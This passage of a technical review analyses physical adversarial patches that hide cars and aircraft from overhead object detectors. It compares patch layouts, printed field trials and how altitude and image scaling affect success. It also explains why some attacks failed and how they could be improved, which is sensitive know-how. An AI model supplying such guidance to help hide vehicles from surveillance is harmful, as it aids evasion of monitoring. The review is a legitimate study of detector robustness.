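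A nearby pattern can lower the score by spoiling those cues, as any clutter would. Random strips around a car probably work this way, and they halved mAP in Woo and Lee's edited images. An optimised pattern can also produce evidence against the object. YOLOv3's last layer calculates the raw objectness value as a weighted sum of features, some of which have negative weights. Ordinary asphalt presumably activates these negatively weighted features only mildly. The optimisation searches for colours that activate them strongly. If the resulting negative contributions are large enough, they outweigh the positive contribution from the car, whose pixels are unchanged.

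*Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* (2023) uses Grad-CAM to examine whether detectors rely on an object's surroundings. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions whose features raised a network's score. The maps highlight both the planes and the ground around them, and the paper concludes that context plays an important role in aerial detection. The maps alone are weak evidence, because Grad-CAM works on a coarse internal grid and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heat around a small plane would therefore spill over its edges even if the ground had no effect on the score. A patch that suppresses detection of an object without touching it is much stronger evidence that the detector relies on context.

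### Roof, surrounding and two-sided patches on cars

Du and colleagues designed two patch layouts for cars, one on the car's roof and one on the ground around it. Woo and Lee tested both and added a third. The printed roof patch measures 1,189 by 841 millimetres, the size of an A0 sheet. The surrounding patch consists of three strips, each 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres, in the shape of the letter Π. Du and colleagues wanted this design to leave the car unmodified, so that a driver could just drive into the pattern. Woo and Lee's two-sided patch keeps the left and right strips and drops the one across the end.

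At 15 centimetres per pixel, a strip 20 centimetres wide is little more than one pixel across, so it appears almost as a coloured line along the edge of the car. The roof patch would be about eight pixels by six.

Woo and Lee pasted all three layouts into images of the side street, where YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 56.2 per cent without any patch:

| Layout | Printed area | mAP, random pixels | mAP, computed patch | AORR, random pixels | AORR, computed patch |
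|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 1.0 m² | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 72.6% |
| Surrounding, three strips | 1.9 m² | 27.3% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 85.5% |
| Two-sided, two strips | 1.3 m² | 39.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 67.4% |

They left the car park out of this comparison because the cars were parked so close together that the patches would have interfered with one another. An attacker would have the same problem, since a full car park may not have room for strips on the ground.

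Three strips did better than two on both AORR and mAP, and removing the strip across the end lowered AORR by 18 points. The surrounding patch is clearly stronger than the roof patch by AORR, at 85.5 per cent against 72.6, but the roof patch is slightly stronger by mAP, which it leaves at 5.98 per cent compared with 7.46 for the surrounding patch.

Both results can be true because AORR averages how far the scores fall, while mAP depends on which cars the detector still finds. Take ten cars that each score 0.90 without a patch, and two invented patches, A and B:

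| | Scores with the patch | AORR | Cars still detected at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | all ten cars at 0.25 | 72% | 0 |
| Patch B | nine cars at 0.05, one at 0.70 | 87% | 1 |

Patch B lowers the scores further on average than patch A, but it fails to hide one car, while patch A hides them all. For the nine cars that both patches hide, lowering the score from 0.25 to 0.05 raises AORR but doesn't change what the detector reports. The strips would produce figures like those in the study if they worked extremely well around most cars and poorly around a few, perhaps where a kerb or a shadow changes the scene.

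AORR and mAP also treat boxes differently. To calculate AORR, Du and colleagues lower the detection threshold almost to zero. For each box in the clean image, they then take the highest-scoring box in the edited image that overlaps it sufficiently. A false box elsewhere on the street has no effect on AORR, but it can lower mAP. A patch can also lower mAP by shifting or shrinking the box around a car until it no longer fits well enough to count as correct, even if the box's score stays high. A pattern in the middle of the roof might well do this, since it breaks up the car's shape.

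Another result in the same study suggests that such effects matter. Woo and Lee added synthetic weather while computing a second roof patch. Its AORR was only 54 per cent, 19 points less than that of the ordinary roof patch, yet it reduced mAP further, to 4.1 per cent. At these average rates, a car with an objectness score of 0.90 would fall to 0.41 with the second patch and to 0.24 with the ordinary one. If the average fall in objectness determined mAP, the second patch should have left a higher mAP. Something else must account for part of the mAP figures, perhaps misplaced boxes, false boxes or variation in scores between cars.

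Woo and Lee describe the two measures as consistent. They are consistent in comparisons of patched and clean images, but not in ranking the roof patch against the surrounding one. The 1.5-point gap in mAP is also too small to support a ranking without repeated runs.

Much of the roof patch's low mAP comes from covering the car, as its control shows. The computed patterns removed 70 per cent of the mAP that remained with their controls on the roof, 73 per cent around the car and 73 per cent on its two sides, so position made little difference by this measure. It made more difference to AORR, where the computed patches exceeded their controls by 44 points on the roof, 52 on the two sides and 65 around the car. In edited images, a pattern around the car therefore suppresses the car's score at least as well as one on it, although printed patches generally worked better on the roof.

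This seems to contradict the result for aircraft, where the patch beside the plane was by far the weaker one, but the layouts were very different. Adhikari and colleagues put one square next to the plane and left most of its surroundings unchanged, while the strips run along three sides of the car. A car is also much smaller than an airliner, so the detector has fewer pixels of the object to use and the surroundings probably matter more. The detectors differed too, and we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters most.

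### A patterned ground beneath the aircraft

A bigger patch on a plane covers more of it, and a patch beside the plane leaves most of the surroundings unchanged. Putting the pattern on the ground under the plane avoids both problems. *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (2022) proposed placing objects on a patterned background, on the grounds that pasting patches onto objects one by one is awkward when their shapes are complex. Lian, Wang and colleagues developed the idea for aircraft in *CBA* (Contextual Background Attack, 2023).

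The case for patterning the ground around an aircraft rests on three observations: larger patches work better, patches closer to the object work better, and heat maps suggest that detectors use the surroundings. A patterned ground can be as large as the aircraft and touch its whole outline without covering any of it.

To compute the pattern, the researchers photograph a model aircraft against a black backdrop. Software extracts the aircraft's outline and turns it into a mask *M*, which is 1 on the aircraft and 0 everywhere else. The patch is then

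*P* = *M* · *A* + (1 − *M*) · *B*,

where *A* is the photograph and *B* is the adjustable pattern. The result is a square picture of an aircraft standing on a gaudy ground. The optimisation changes only the ground, and the aircraft keeps its own pixels.

To put this patch into the training images, Lian and colleagues pasted the whole square, including its photographed aircraft, next to each real plane. They had first tried to fit the ground pattern around the real planes, using a detector that also estimates which way a plane points. But planes differ in shape and the camera angle varies, so the cut-out did not match and the pattern covered parts of the aircraft.

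The patch's size and position depend on the real plane's bounding box. For a box *w* pixels wide and *h* pixels high, the square patch has sides of √(*r* · *w* · *h*) pixels, where *r* is the chosen ratio of patch area to box area. With a box of 60 by 50 pixels and a ratio of 0.04, the patch has sides of about 11 pixels. Lian and colleagues used the same size rule in their 2022 benchmark. A second setting fixes the patch's distance from the plane as a fraction of the box's height.

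Each training image then contains real planes beside the pattern and photographed planes on it. The loss is the average objectness of all the planes the detector finds, plus a smoothness term with a weight of 1.5. Minimising this loss favours a pattern that suppresses planes in both positions, so one sheet might also hide a neighbouring aircraft.

This way of training makes the results in edited images harder to interpret. Lian and colleagues again pasted the square next to the real planes, so the AP figures measure how well it hides an aircraft beside it, which is not its main purpose. CBA still often did better than the older patches, even though the photographed aircraft takes up part of the square and contributes no pattern. Evidence for the intended use comes from trials with 1:400 scale models placed on the printed pattern, in which several detectors missed all 18 aircraft.

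In those trials, the researchers also tested patches from their own earlier method at the same size and in the same place as the CBA pattern, and the detections barely changed. A large, colourful background is therefore not enough by itself to prevent detection. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't replace a control with random pixels or a plain coloured sheet.

The method has practical drawbacks that do not show up with scale models. A ground as large as an airliner's bounding box, 40 by 36 metres, covers 1,440 square metres, 100 times the area of the small patch on the same plane. Adhikari and colleagues argued that a patch that must cover a large part of a plane offers no advantage over a camouflage net. That objection applies only in part here, because a flat sheet is easier to lay on an apron than a net is to drape over a tail. But the plane has to stop on the sheet in the right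 place and direction, and it loses its protection when it taxies away. The computed ground also follows the outline of one aircraft type, so a different type would cover some of the pattern or leave gaps around its edges.

Later work keeps the patterned ground but changes other parts of the design. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) splits the background patch into two segments and uses two detectors to optimise them separately, to make the patch work on more detectors. In *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues try to balance the patch's effect against how easily people notice the pattern, a serious concern for a brightly coloured sheet the size of an aircraft.

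### Trading area against effect

The main drawback of a background patch is the area it needs, which is why the Pareto method of Li and colleagues (2025), as Woo and Lee describe it, weighs area against effect. An ordinary loss could do this by adding a penalty for area, but someone would have to decide in advance how large a drop in AP justifies each extra square metre. A Pareto search avoids that decision because it discards a patch only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one, which leaves a range of compromises to choose from.

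For example, among the aircraft layouts, the small patch covers 1 per cent of the box's area and leaves an AP of 37.8 per cent, while the large patch covers 4 per cent and leaves an AP of 5.6 per cent. Both stay because neither has both the smaller area and the lower AP. The pair of small patches drops out because it uses a little more area than the single small patch and hides planes no better. The patch beside the plane also drops out because it uses as much area as the large patch on top but leaves an AP of 83.3 per cent.

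The same figures show diminishing returns. The first 1 per cent of the box's area lowers AP by 62 points, and the next 3 per cent lower it by another 32, or about 11 points per additional 1 per cent. If patterned grounds behave similarly, a much smaller sheet than CBA's could keep a good part of the effect. However, area is only a rough measure of how hard a patch is to deploy. The three strips around a car use nearly twice as much paper as the roof patch, but they don't have to be attached to the car.

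## Trials with printed patches photographed from above

In edited images, strips on the ground around a car lower its objectness score more than a patch on its roof does. Du and colleagues printed both designs, filmed them from above, and found that the roof patch lowered the score more. Most of their patches still lowered the scores considerably when printed. Hartnett and colleagues later filmed a Jeep in the Mojave Desert from a drone and found no frame in which a printed patch worked. The two groups computed their patches very differently, which probably explains more of the disagreement than the printing does.

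### A side street and a car park

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had trained on about 20,000 COWC tiles to find cars. It reached a modest mAP of 50 per cent on the 5,000 tiles they held back for testing, but it gave cars without patches scores above 0.9 in the examples they publish from the two trial sites. They filmed one site, a side street, from a building at a height of 40 metres, and the other, a car park with about 400 spaces, from a drone at 60 metres.

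The researchers used three of their own cars, one grey, one white and one blue. They printed the A0-sized roof patches and the 3.2-metre strips on coated paper, but laid the strips only on the side street. They filmed at 25 frames a second with and without the patches, tracked each car through the footage, and ran the detector on every frame. The trial produced 7,351 frames, just under five minutes of video. The researchers tested only some of the possible combinations of car, light and movement because flights required civil aviation approval and enough staff, and they could not control the weather.

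The table compares the printed results with those from edited images of the same places. The printed column gives one minus the OSR, and the other two columns give the AORR.

| Scene and patch | Fall in objectness, printed patch | Edited images, computed patch | Edited images, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 66 to 80% (six results) | 71% | 29% |
| Side street, three strips | 25% and 57% | 81% | 22% |
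| Car park, roof | 25%, 49% and 79% | 88% | 51% |

The OSR ranged from 0.197 to 0.746 for roof patches, and the weaker of the two strip results was 0.748. Du and colleagues report reductions of 25 to 85 per cent, but their lowest OSR, 0.197, is a reduction of about 80 per cent.

On the side street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as they had in the edited images. Their six results average 73 per cent, against 71 in the edited images. In the car park the average was 51 per cent, against 88. The grey car's OSR rose from 0.251 on the street to 0.509 in the car park, and the white car's from 0.285 to 0.746, although both cars stood in the sun at both sites. The height and the camera differed between the sites, and so did the pattern, because the researchers computed a separate patch for each. We can't tell from the trial which of these changes made the difference.

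Nine of the eleven results fall below 0.56, the OSR needed to hide a car that scores 0.90 without a patch. Both failures were with the white car, one with strips on the side street and the other with a roof patch in the car park. The grey car's OSR of 0.509 in the car park would give it an average score of 0.46, so close to the threshold that the detector would probably still find it in a fair number of frames.

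### Why the strips lost their lead

The researchers tested both designs on two of the cars, each standing in the sun on the side street. The grey car's OSR was 0.251 with the roof patch and 0.429 with the strips. The white car's was 0.285 with the roof patch and 0.748 with the strips. In the paper's opening illustration, the strips reduce a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. That ratio of 0.32 is better than the strips' average for either car.

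Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on an exact position relative to the car, which can be guaranteed in software but not on a street. A small placement error, a change of viewpoint or a partly hidden strip disturbs this arrangement. A roof patch stays in the same place on the car even when the car moves.

This explanation fits the way Du and colleagues computed the strips, with random changes in size and rotation but no sideways shifts. A strip is only 20 centimetres wide, so a driver who stops 20 centimetres off centre shifts the car by a full strip width. A pattern that works at one distance from the door might do little at another. Adding random sideways shifts to the optimisation would be an easy test of this.

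A trial with two cars on one street is enough to show that a ranking from edited images can reverse outdoors, but too small to show that roof patches are better in general.

### The random pattern nobody printed

Du and colleagues made random-pattern controls for their edited images but never printed one. The effect they measured outdoors therefore includes any effect a sheet of random colours would have had by covering part of the roof.

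This matters most in the car park, where random pixels on the roof already cut objectness by 51 per cent in the edited images. Two of the three printed results are lower, at 49 and 25 per cent, and the average of all three is also 51 per cent. If these figures are taken at face value, any brightly coloured sheet of paper might have reduced objectness as much for two of the cars.

That verdict may be too harsh or too lenient, because the figure for random patches is not very stable. It fell to 29 per cent when the researchers added synthetic weather to the same edited images. It is also an average over many parked cars, whereas each printed result is for one car. A few more minutes of filming with a printed random patch would have removed most of this uncertainty.

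The side-street results on roofs are better evidence that the computed pattern has an effect. The weakest of the six, at 66 per cent, is more than double the 29 per cent that random pixels achieved in edited images. The strips around the white car achieved 25 per cent against 22 for random pixels, so the computed pattern accounts for almost none of their effect.

The number of frames also overstates the evidence, since successive frames of the same parked car are nearly identical. Shrestha and colleagues make this point about their own data and calculate their confidence intervals over vehicles instead of images. By that standard, Du and colleagues have a sample of three vehicles. All eight of their results from the side street also rely on the same small baseline of 526 frames without patches, about 21 seconds of video.

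### One set of measurements in two papers

The physical results in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper appear to come from Du and colleagues' trial, although the paper reads like a replication. Woo and Lee describe printing the patches, putting them on three vehicles under their control, and filming a side street from 40 metres and a car park from 60. But the caption of their table of physical results credits Du and colleagues, and the OSR values are the same. Their frame counts, 5,225 for the side street and 2,126 for the car park, also exactly match the totals of Du and colleagues' footage with and without patches.

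Woo and Lee ran their own experiments with edited images, which add to the evidence on patch placement and smoothing. Their outdoor figures add no new evidence to Du and colleagues' 2021 trial, and their conclusion that roof patches hold up better in the physical world is an interpretation of that trial's footage.

The duplication has already affected later work. Shrestha and colleagues cite Du and colleagues for the finding that the attack carries over to the physical world. They separately cite Woo and Lee for a large gap between digital and physical effectiveness, which they count as support for their own negative result. Both descriptions are defensible, but both are based on the same eleven numbers.

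### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

The RAND trial took place on a property in Kern County, California, with cabins, a garage, Joshua trees and a lot of loose dirt. Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler as it drove around. They collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), with some shots of the drone climbing, descending or swooping towards the vehicle. All but one sequence had a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The sun caused glare on the Jeep, which also kicked up dust and passed behind trees.

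Hartnett and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further on xView satellite images, COWC, and drone photographs of a military vehicle in the desert, respectively. None of them suited the site especially well. The first version had an mAP of zero on overhead images even without a patch. The xView version reached 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline model released by the xView competition's organisers. Hartnett's team defends the choice by arguing that many real users will also run lightly adapted models in conditions unlike those in the training images.

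For the main experiments they printed two patches on matte paper. Each was 4 feet square (1.5 square metres), 50% larger in area than Du and colleagues' roof patches. They also tried office paper, smaller posters and fabric. In some sequences a patch lay on the Jeep's roof, and in others the patches lay on the ground along its route.

The patches failed to produce false boxes inside the printed area or to suppress detections of real objects nearby. In the published frames, the xView version still detects the Jeep, usually as some kind of truck and once, at close range, as a building. The patches failed at every altitude tested, although the researchers had expected them to fail only above a certain altitude.

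They then ran several checks to see whether they had simply made a mistake:

- When they photographed the prints close up with a phone, the detector drew many false boxes on them.
- When they photographed a white wall, the detector found nothing, so the phone itself was not causing the false boxes.
- When they pasted a patch digitally into a frame of the desert footage, it worked.
- When they photographed the Jeep with a phone after attaching several prints to it, no false boxes appeared on the prints.

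The close-up photographs suggest that printing preserved the patches at least moderately well, and the pasted patch shows that the desert background did not make them ineffective. The remaining possible explanations are the light and the size of the patch in the picture.

### What printing does to the colours

The printer, paper, daylight and camera each change a patch's colours before the image reaches the detector. Shrestha and colleagues printed a colour chart and found a median difference of 14.4 units between the requested and printed colours on their colour-difference scale. For the worst 5% of colours, the difference was at least 24.9 units. The printed colours were also much duller than the requested ones, while the optimisation is free to choose vivid colours. When the researchers computed a patch from an evenly spaced list of screen colours, the median distance from its colours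 to the nearest printable colour was 8 units.

*Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which concerns object detection in general, compares a computed patch with a photograph of its print on ordinary paper and finds the print less saturated. In edited images, a simple digital imitation of the printed patch performed much like the computed patch in the same position. This did not match the results with real prints, which suggests that duller colours were not the whole problem.

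Part of the remainder may come from the camera, which adjusts colour and contrast before it saves an image. Unlike the printer, the camera on someone else's drone is outside the attacker's control. Woo and Lee cite work on person detectors by Wei and colleagues (2024), which found that differences in how cameras process images can strongly affect an attack.

The non-printability score, the usual remedy for colours a printer cannot reproduce, has too little weight to have much effect. Shrestha and colleagues account for the printer's limits directly with a measured list of inks, while the harmonisation method of Chen and colleagues (2024) matches the patch's colours to the scene. Without harmonisation, the software pastes a patch with full screen colours into, say, a hazy, slightly blue photograph, and the optimisation comes to rely on a contrast that no camera would record. An attacker could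 use both corrections, because matching the scene does not guarantee that a colour can be printed, and even printable colours can look different in shade.

Colour loss alone does not seem to ruin a patch. In their 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto planes in an aerial image. This tests the effects of printing and photography, but not of distance. The planes' detection scores fell markedly, in some cases from nearly 1 to nothing. The roof patches on the side street worked as well when printed as they did in edited images, and the RAND patches still affected the detector in close-up photographs.

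Printing can also lose fine detail. Lian and colleagues computed their patches at only 50 by 50 pixels because they reasoned that a simpler pattern would lose less in printing. In their later work on patterned grounds, they printed patches made with five different weights on the smoothness penalty and tested them on model aircraft. Patches with little or no smoothing lost much of their effect in print, and those with very heavy smoothing were too simple to work. They tested the patches against only one detector, SSD, but the results are direct physical evidence for a penalty that other studies have mostly justified with edited images.

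### Why the outdoor trials disagree

| | Side street and car park | Mojave Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3, trained on overhead cars | four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Aim of the optimisation | lower the highest objectness score | increase the whole training loss |
| Random changes to the patch | size, angle, brightness, contrast, noise | none, except size for one patch |
| Images for computing the patch | photographs of the same two places | existing image sets from elsewhere |
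| Camera height | 40 and 60 m | mostly about 120 m |
| Measurement | objectness of each car in every frame | missing or false boxes in the frames |

The desert patches were a poor choice for hiding a vehicle because Lee and Kolter's attack also rewards false boxes. In Hartnett and colleagues' edited images of the military vehicle, the smaller patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, but average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so even a perfect physical copy of that patch would probably not have hidden the Jeep.

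Hartnett and colleagues knew this but put a patch on the Jeep anyway, because the Jeep carried it past many backgrounds. In their trial, this kind of patch had no visible effect outdoors, but that is weak evidence about a patch computed to lower objectness.

The patch's size in the image is probably the most important practical difference. Du and colleagues pasted each patch into their training images at roughly its real size on the car. The smaller xView patch in the RAND study was 160 pixels wide in images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, equivalent to a sheet 48 metres across. The printed sheet was 1.2 metres across, about one-fortieth of that width.

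The drone's camera then changed the patch's size again. Shrestha and colleagues simulate a typical drone camera with an 84-degree field of view. Pointed straight down from 400 feet, such a camera would capture a strip of ground about 220 metres wide. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 11 centimetres, and the printed patch would be about 11 pixels wide, compared with the 160 pixels at which it was optimised. Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking a patch by about a tenth in an edited image could cancel its effect, so it is no surprise that the print did nothing. They optimised only one patch with random resizing, and only at scales between half and double.

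They also suspect that the patch's size contributed to the failure, though they couldn't test this directly outdoors. Pasting the patch digitally into the desert frames, at the same size as the print appeared there, would help check this. If the digital patch also failed, paper, ink and sunlight would have had little to do with the result.

The measurements differ as well. Du and colleagues could detect a fall in a car's score from 0.90 to 0.67, even though the detector would still report the car. Hartnett and colleagues published no average scores with and without the patch, so they could have missed a weak effect like the one on the white car, though probably not a strong one like that on the blue car.

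These differences make the two results compatible. A roof patch can work from 40 or 60 metres if the attacker knows the detector, has photographs of the place and gets the size about right. The patches that failed from 120 metres were computed on other images, at the wrong size and with a loss that favours false boxes. Hartnett and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the real-world threat may be overstated. That is a fair warning about claims based on edited images, but their trial is a poor basis for estimating what a well-prepared attacker could do.

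Hartnett and colleagues argue that a patch is a serious threat only if it works at least as well as cheaper deceptions, such as ordinary camouflage. This objection applies to both trials, because neither group put a plain tarpaulin or a camouflage net over the vehicle for comparison.

### Model aircraft on a table

Nobody in these studies printed a patch for a full-sized aeroplane. For their 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues photographed model aircraft with printed patches from several angles and distances, but they present the results mainly as example pictures. In their 2023 trial of patterned grounds, they used 18 models at a scale of 1:400, an office laser printer and 20 detectors. When a plane's score fell below 0.2, they counted the plane as missed and recorded its score as zero. They then averaged the scores of all 18 planes.

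The geometry of such a trial can be right. An object's length in the image, in pixels, is

*L*px = *f* · *L* / *d*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *L* is the object's length and *d* is its distance from the camera. If *L* and *d* both shrink by a factor of 400, the image stays the same size. A 40-metre airliner becomes a 10-centimetre model, and a camera one metre above the table stands in for one at 400 metres.

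The table gives the average scores for six of the detectors, each facing patches computed against it. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Patch on the plane | Patch beside the plane | Patterned ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Swin-based detector | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
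| VarifocalNet | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The patterned ground worked best against all six detectors, though not equally well. VarifocalNet still found 15 of the 18 planes. Faster R-CNN's scores averaged 0.26 but varied widely. It missed 11 planes, scored three at around 0.3 and detected the other four with scores of at least 0.93. The older patches often failed. YOLOv3, for example, found every plane that carried a patch computed to fool it.

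These figures show a reversal similar to the one with the cars. In the edited images of the 2022 benchmark, Lian and colleagues found that patches beside the plane were stronger than patches on it against seven of ten detectors. In their detailed results for printed patches, the average score was lower with patches on the plane for 14 of 16 detectors. The stronger placement differed between the two tests for YOLOv5n, Faster R-CNN and the Swin-based detector. The comparison is inexact because the edited tests measured AP and the tabletop tests measured scores, but the reversal makes the result from two cars more believable. It also suggests that misplacement is only part of the explanation, because a patch is much easier to place accurately on a table than on a street.

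The detailed results lack scores for the same 18 model planes without patches. One plane scored zero against seven of the 16 detectors with every kind of patch, including the generally weak ones placed beside it. Those detectors may have had trouble finding that plane even without a patch, but checking this would require pictures of it without one.

A tabletop test also leaves out much of what makes overhead photography difficult. There is no haze across a metre of indoor air, and the camera does not shake and drift as it would on a drone in flight. A laser printer can produce the patterned ground for a model as one flat, clean sheet. For a real airliner, someone would have to join many large sheets or paint the apron, then keep the surface free of seams, wrinkles, puddles and tyre marks. Lian and colleagues also used a photograph of a model aircraft to compute the pattern, so their test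 objects may have resembled it more closely than a real plane would.

The most recent trial with printed patches also used toy vehicles and had a negative result. In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues put scaled-down printed patches on die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its patch from the same position, so that light, angle and automatic exposure would match. They had planned to calculate the camera's position from a frame of printed markers, but someone reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they used each vehicle's known length instead, with the same formula as above.

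None of the patches hid a vehicle. From this the researchers calculate that the true success rate is unlikely to be above 13.3 per cent. For zero successes in *n* attempts, the upper limit is

*p*max = 1 − α^(1/*n*),

where α is the accepted chance of error. With the usual α of 0.05, a limit of 13.3 per cent corresponds to 21 attempts. The simulated success rate was 12.1 per cent, just inside the limit. If that were also the real rate, 21 attempts would all fail about 7 per cent of the time. The trial therefore makes a high success rate unlikely for these heavily restricted patches, but it cannot show that printing made them any worse than they already were in simulation.

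## Altitude, image resolution and viewing angle

The patches that failed over the Mojave were about 11 pixels wide in the drone's footage, compared with 160 in the images used to compute them. A patch's width in pixels depends on the camera's height, lens and sensor, and on any shrinking of the image before detection. The viewing angle also matters, because a flat sheet on a roof looks narrower from the side.

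### From metres to pixels

A camera's lens projects the ground onto a sensor, which is a grid of light-sensitive pixels. Lines drawn from the two edges of one pixel through the centre of the lens reach the ground some distance apart, and that distance is the ground sample distance. The small triangle inside the camera has the same proportions as the large one beneath it. For a camera pointing straight down, this gives

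*g* = *H* · *p* / *f*,

where *g* is the ground sample distance, *H* the height, *p* the pixel pitch (the spacing of the pixels on the sensor) and *f* the focal length of the lens. A patch *s* metres wide then spans *s* / *g* pixels.

Doubling the camera's height halves a patch's width in pixels, but doubling the focal length restores it, so height alone is a poor guide to how well a camera resolves a patch. Du and colleagues photographed a side street from 40 metres with a 15–45 mm zoom lens. At that height, the same patch could be three times as wide in pixels at 45 mm as at 15 mm.

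A patch 1.2 metres wide spans 4 pixels at 0.30 metres per pixel, the resolution of the xView satellite images, and 8 pixels at COWC's 0.15 metres. With three colour values per pixel, a square patch of that width gives the detector 48 values at xView's resolution, whereas each of the 160-pixel patches was computed as 76,800 values. In xView images, usually only three pixels across the width show the patch alone, because the pixel grid rarely lines up with the patch's edges and the outermost pixels mix in the surrounding paint.

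The drone over the car park had a much closer view. It carried a DJI Zenmuse X7 camera with a 24-millimetre lens at 60 metres. Du and colleagues do not give the sensor width or the video resolution, so this calculation assumes a sensor 23.5 millimetres wide and video 3,840 pixels across. The pixel pitch is then 0.0061 millimetres and the ground sample distance is

60 m × 0.0061 mm / 24 mm ≈ 0.015 m.

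The roof patch, which measures 1,189 by 841 millimetres, would be about 78 by 55 pixels in the video, or 39 by 27 if the video was only 1,920 pixels across. At the higher resolution, the drone would have to climb to nearly 1,200 metres before each pixel covered as much ground as a pixel in xView.

### Why fine detail disappears first

Each pixel records the average of the light from its own square of ground. A broad blotch of colour fills several pixels and comes through almost unchanged, while narrow stripes blend inside a single pixel into one intermediate colour. For smooth light and dark bands that repeat every *w* metres, the share of the original contrast that remains is

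|sin(π*g*/*w*)| / (π*g*/*w*).

The table applies this to a camera looking straight down, with the bands running along the pixel grid. It leaves out lens blur, which would lower all the figures.

| Width of one light-and-dark cycle | Cycles across a 1.2 m patch | Contrast left at 0.30 m per pixel | At 0.15 m | At 0.015 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1 | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.6 m | 2 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
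| 0.3 m | 4 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| 0.15 m | 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

At xView's resolution, little remains of a car-sized patch except its overall colour and blotches about 30 centimetres across. Bands that do not fit the pixels evenly can leave some contrast, but it appears as a false pattern of the wrong width. This pattern changes whenever the drone moves slightly, and an optimisation that never simulated the camera would not have accounted for it.

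A patch can lose its fine detail and still have some effect, as Woo and Lee's nearly single-coloured strips did in edited images.

### Shrinking the frame before detection

The detector often receives less detail than the camera captures, because software shrinks the image first. Woo and Lee, for example, give YOLOv3 images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, just as the sensor averages neighbouring areas of ground. Reducing a frame from *W* to *N* pixels wide increases the ground sample distance from *g* to *g* · *W* / *N*.

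Since *g* · *W* is the width of ground in the frame, the detail that reaches the detector depends only on that width and on *N*. A camera with twice as many pixels makes no difference if it covers the same ground and the software shrinks the frame to the same size. Under the assumptions above, the car-park frame covers 59 metres of ground:

| Treatment of the frame | Ground per pixel | Width of a 1.2 m patch | Length of a 4.5 m car |
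|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 3,840 pixels | 1.5 cm | 78 pixels | 294 pixels |
| Shrunk to 640 pixels | 9 cm | 13 pixels | 49 pixels |
| Shrunk to 256 pixels | 23 cm | 5 pixels | 20 pixels |

The last row implies that, if Du and colleagues shrank their video the way Woo and Lee shrink their images, the roof patches that worked from 60 metres in the outdoor trials were only about 5 pixels by 4 when they reached the detector. That is smaller than the Mojave patches, which measured 11 pixels in the raw footage. Du and colleagues probably did shrink their video somewhat, because they trained their detector on cars roughly 30 pixels long and it easily found the cars in the drone pictures. At full resolution, those cars would have been about ten times as long as the ones in training.

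A patch only a few pixels across may be enough to lower a detector's confidence score for a car, provided the patch was optimised at about that size. If training also shrinks the images, the gradient passes through the shrinking step, so the optimisation gains nothing from detail that the step removes.

Large images can also be cut into squares instead of shrunk, which keeps every pixel the camera recorded. Hartnett and colleagues cut the xView images into squares of 512 pixels, and Van Etten cut drone images into squares of 416. This takes more computing time, since a frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels makes 60 squares of 416 pixels even without overlap. If an attacker computes a patch for a detector that shrinks its frames, but the operator runs the same detector on squares, the patch would appear 15 times as wide as intended. The usual white-box assumption covers the detector's architecture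 and parameters, but the attacker also needs to know how the operator prepares the images.

### How sensitive the Mojave patches were to size

Hartnett and colleagues point out that a patch changes scale twice before it reaches the detector, first when it is printed and again with the distance to the camera. In their trial, the print was about one-fortieth as wide as the 48 metres of ground that the xView patch covered in the images used to compute it. The COWC patch had the same number of pixels but covered 24 metres, so a print of the same size would be about one-twentieth of that width.

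They then tested digitally, without printing a patch, how far its scale could differ from the background's before it stopped working. They pasted a patch into an xView picture, where it disrupted the detector, and then shrank either the patch or the background. Shrinking either one to 89.5 per cent cancelled the effect. The resizing method does not seem to be the cause, since they tried six and showed the results for the one that weakened the patch least. However, the published example covers only one picture, so it does not show how often patches fail at that scale.

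The way the patches were made is a more likely cause of this result than averaging. Most of them stayed at exactly one size for 150,000 optimisation steps, so a pattern could come to depend on how its dots line up with the grid on which the network computes its features. Many versions of Faster R-CNN also resize each picture internally, in which case shrinking the background would enlarge the patch again inside the detector. Averaging cannot account for the result, because shrinking a picture by a tenth leaves its broad shapes intact, and in the second version of the test the patch kept all its original pixels.

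The test shrank the patch but not the vehicle, so the 89.5 per cent figure should not be read as a limit on altitude. The test more closely matches a patch printed too small, or the same patch on a bigger vehicle. A drone climbing from 60 to 67 metres would reduce the patch to about 89.5 per cent of its former size in the image, but it would shrink the vehicle by the same proportion. Simulating that climb would have required shrinking the whole image after the patch was added.

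Because of this finding, they added random resizing for one patch, but saw no noticeable improvement. However, the patch's width ranged from 80 to 320 pixels during optimisation, far wider than the printed patch appeared in the footage, so the result is weak evidence that random resizing doesn't help.

### Patterns with more pixels

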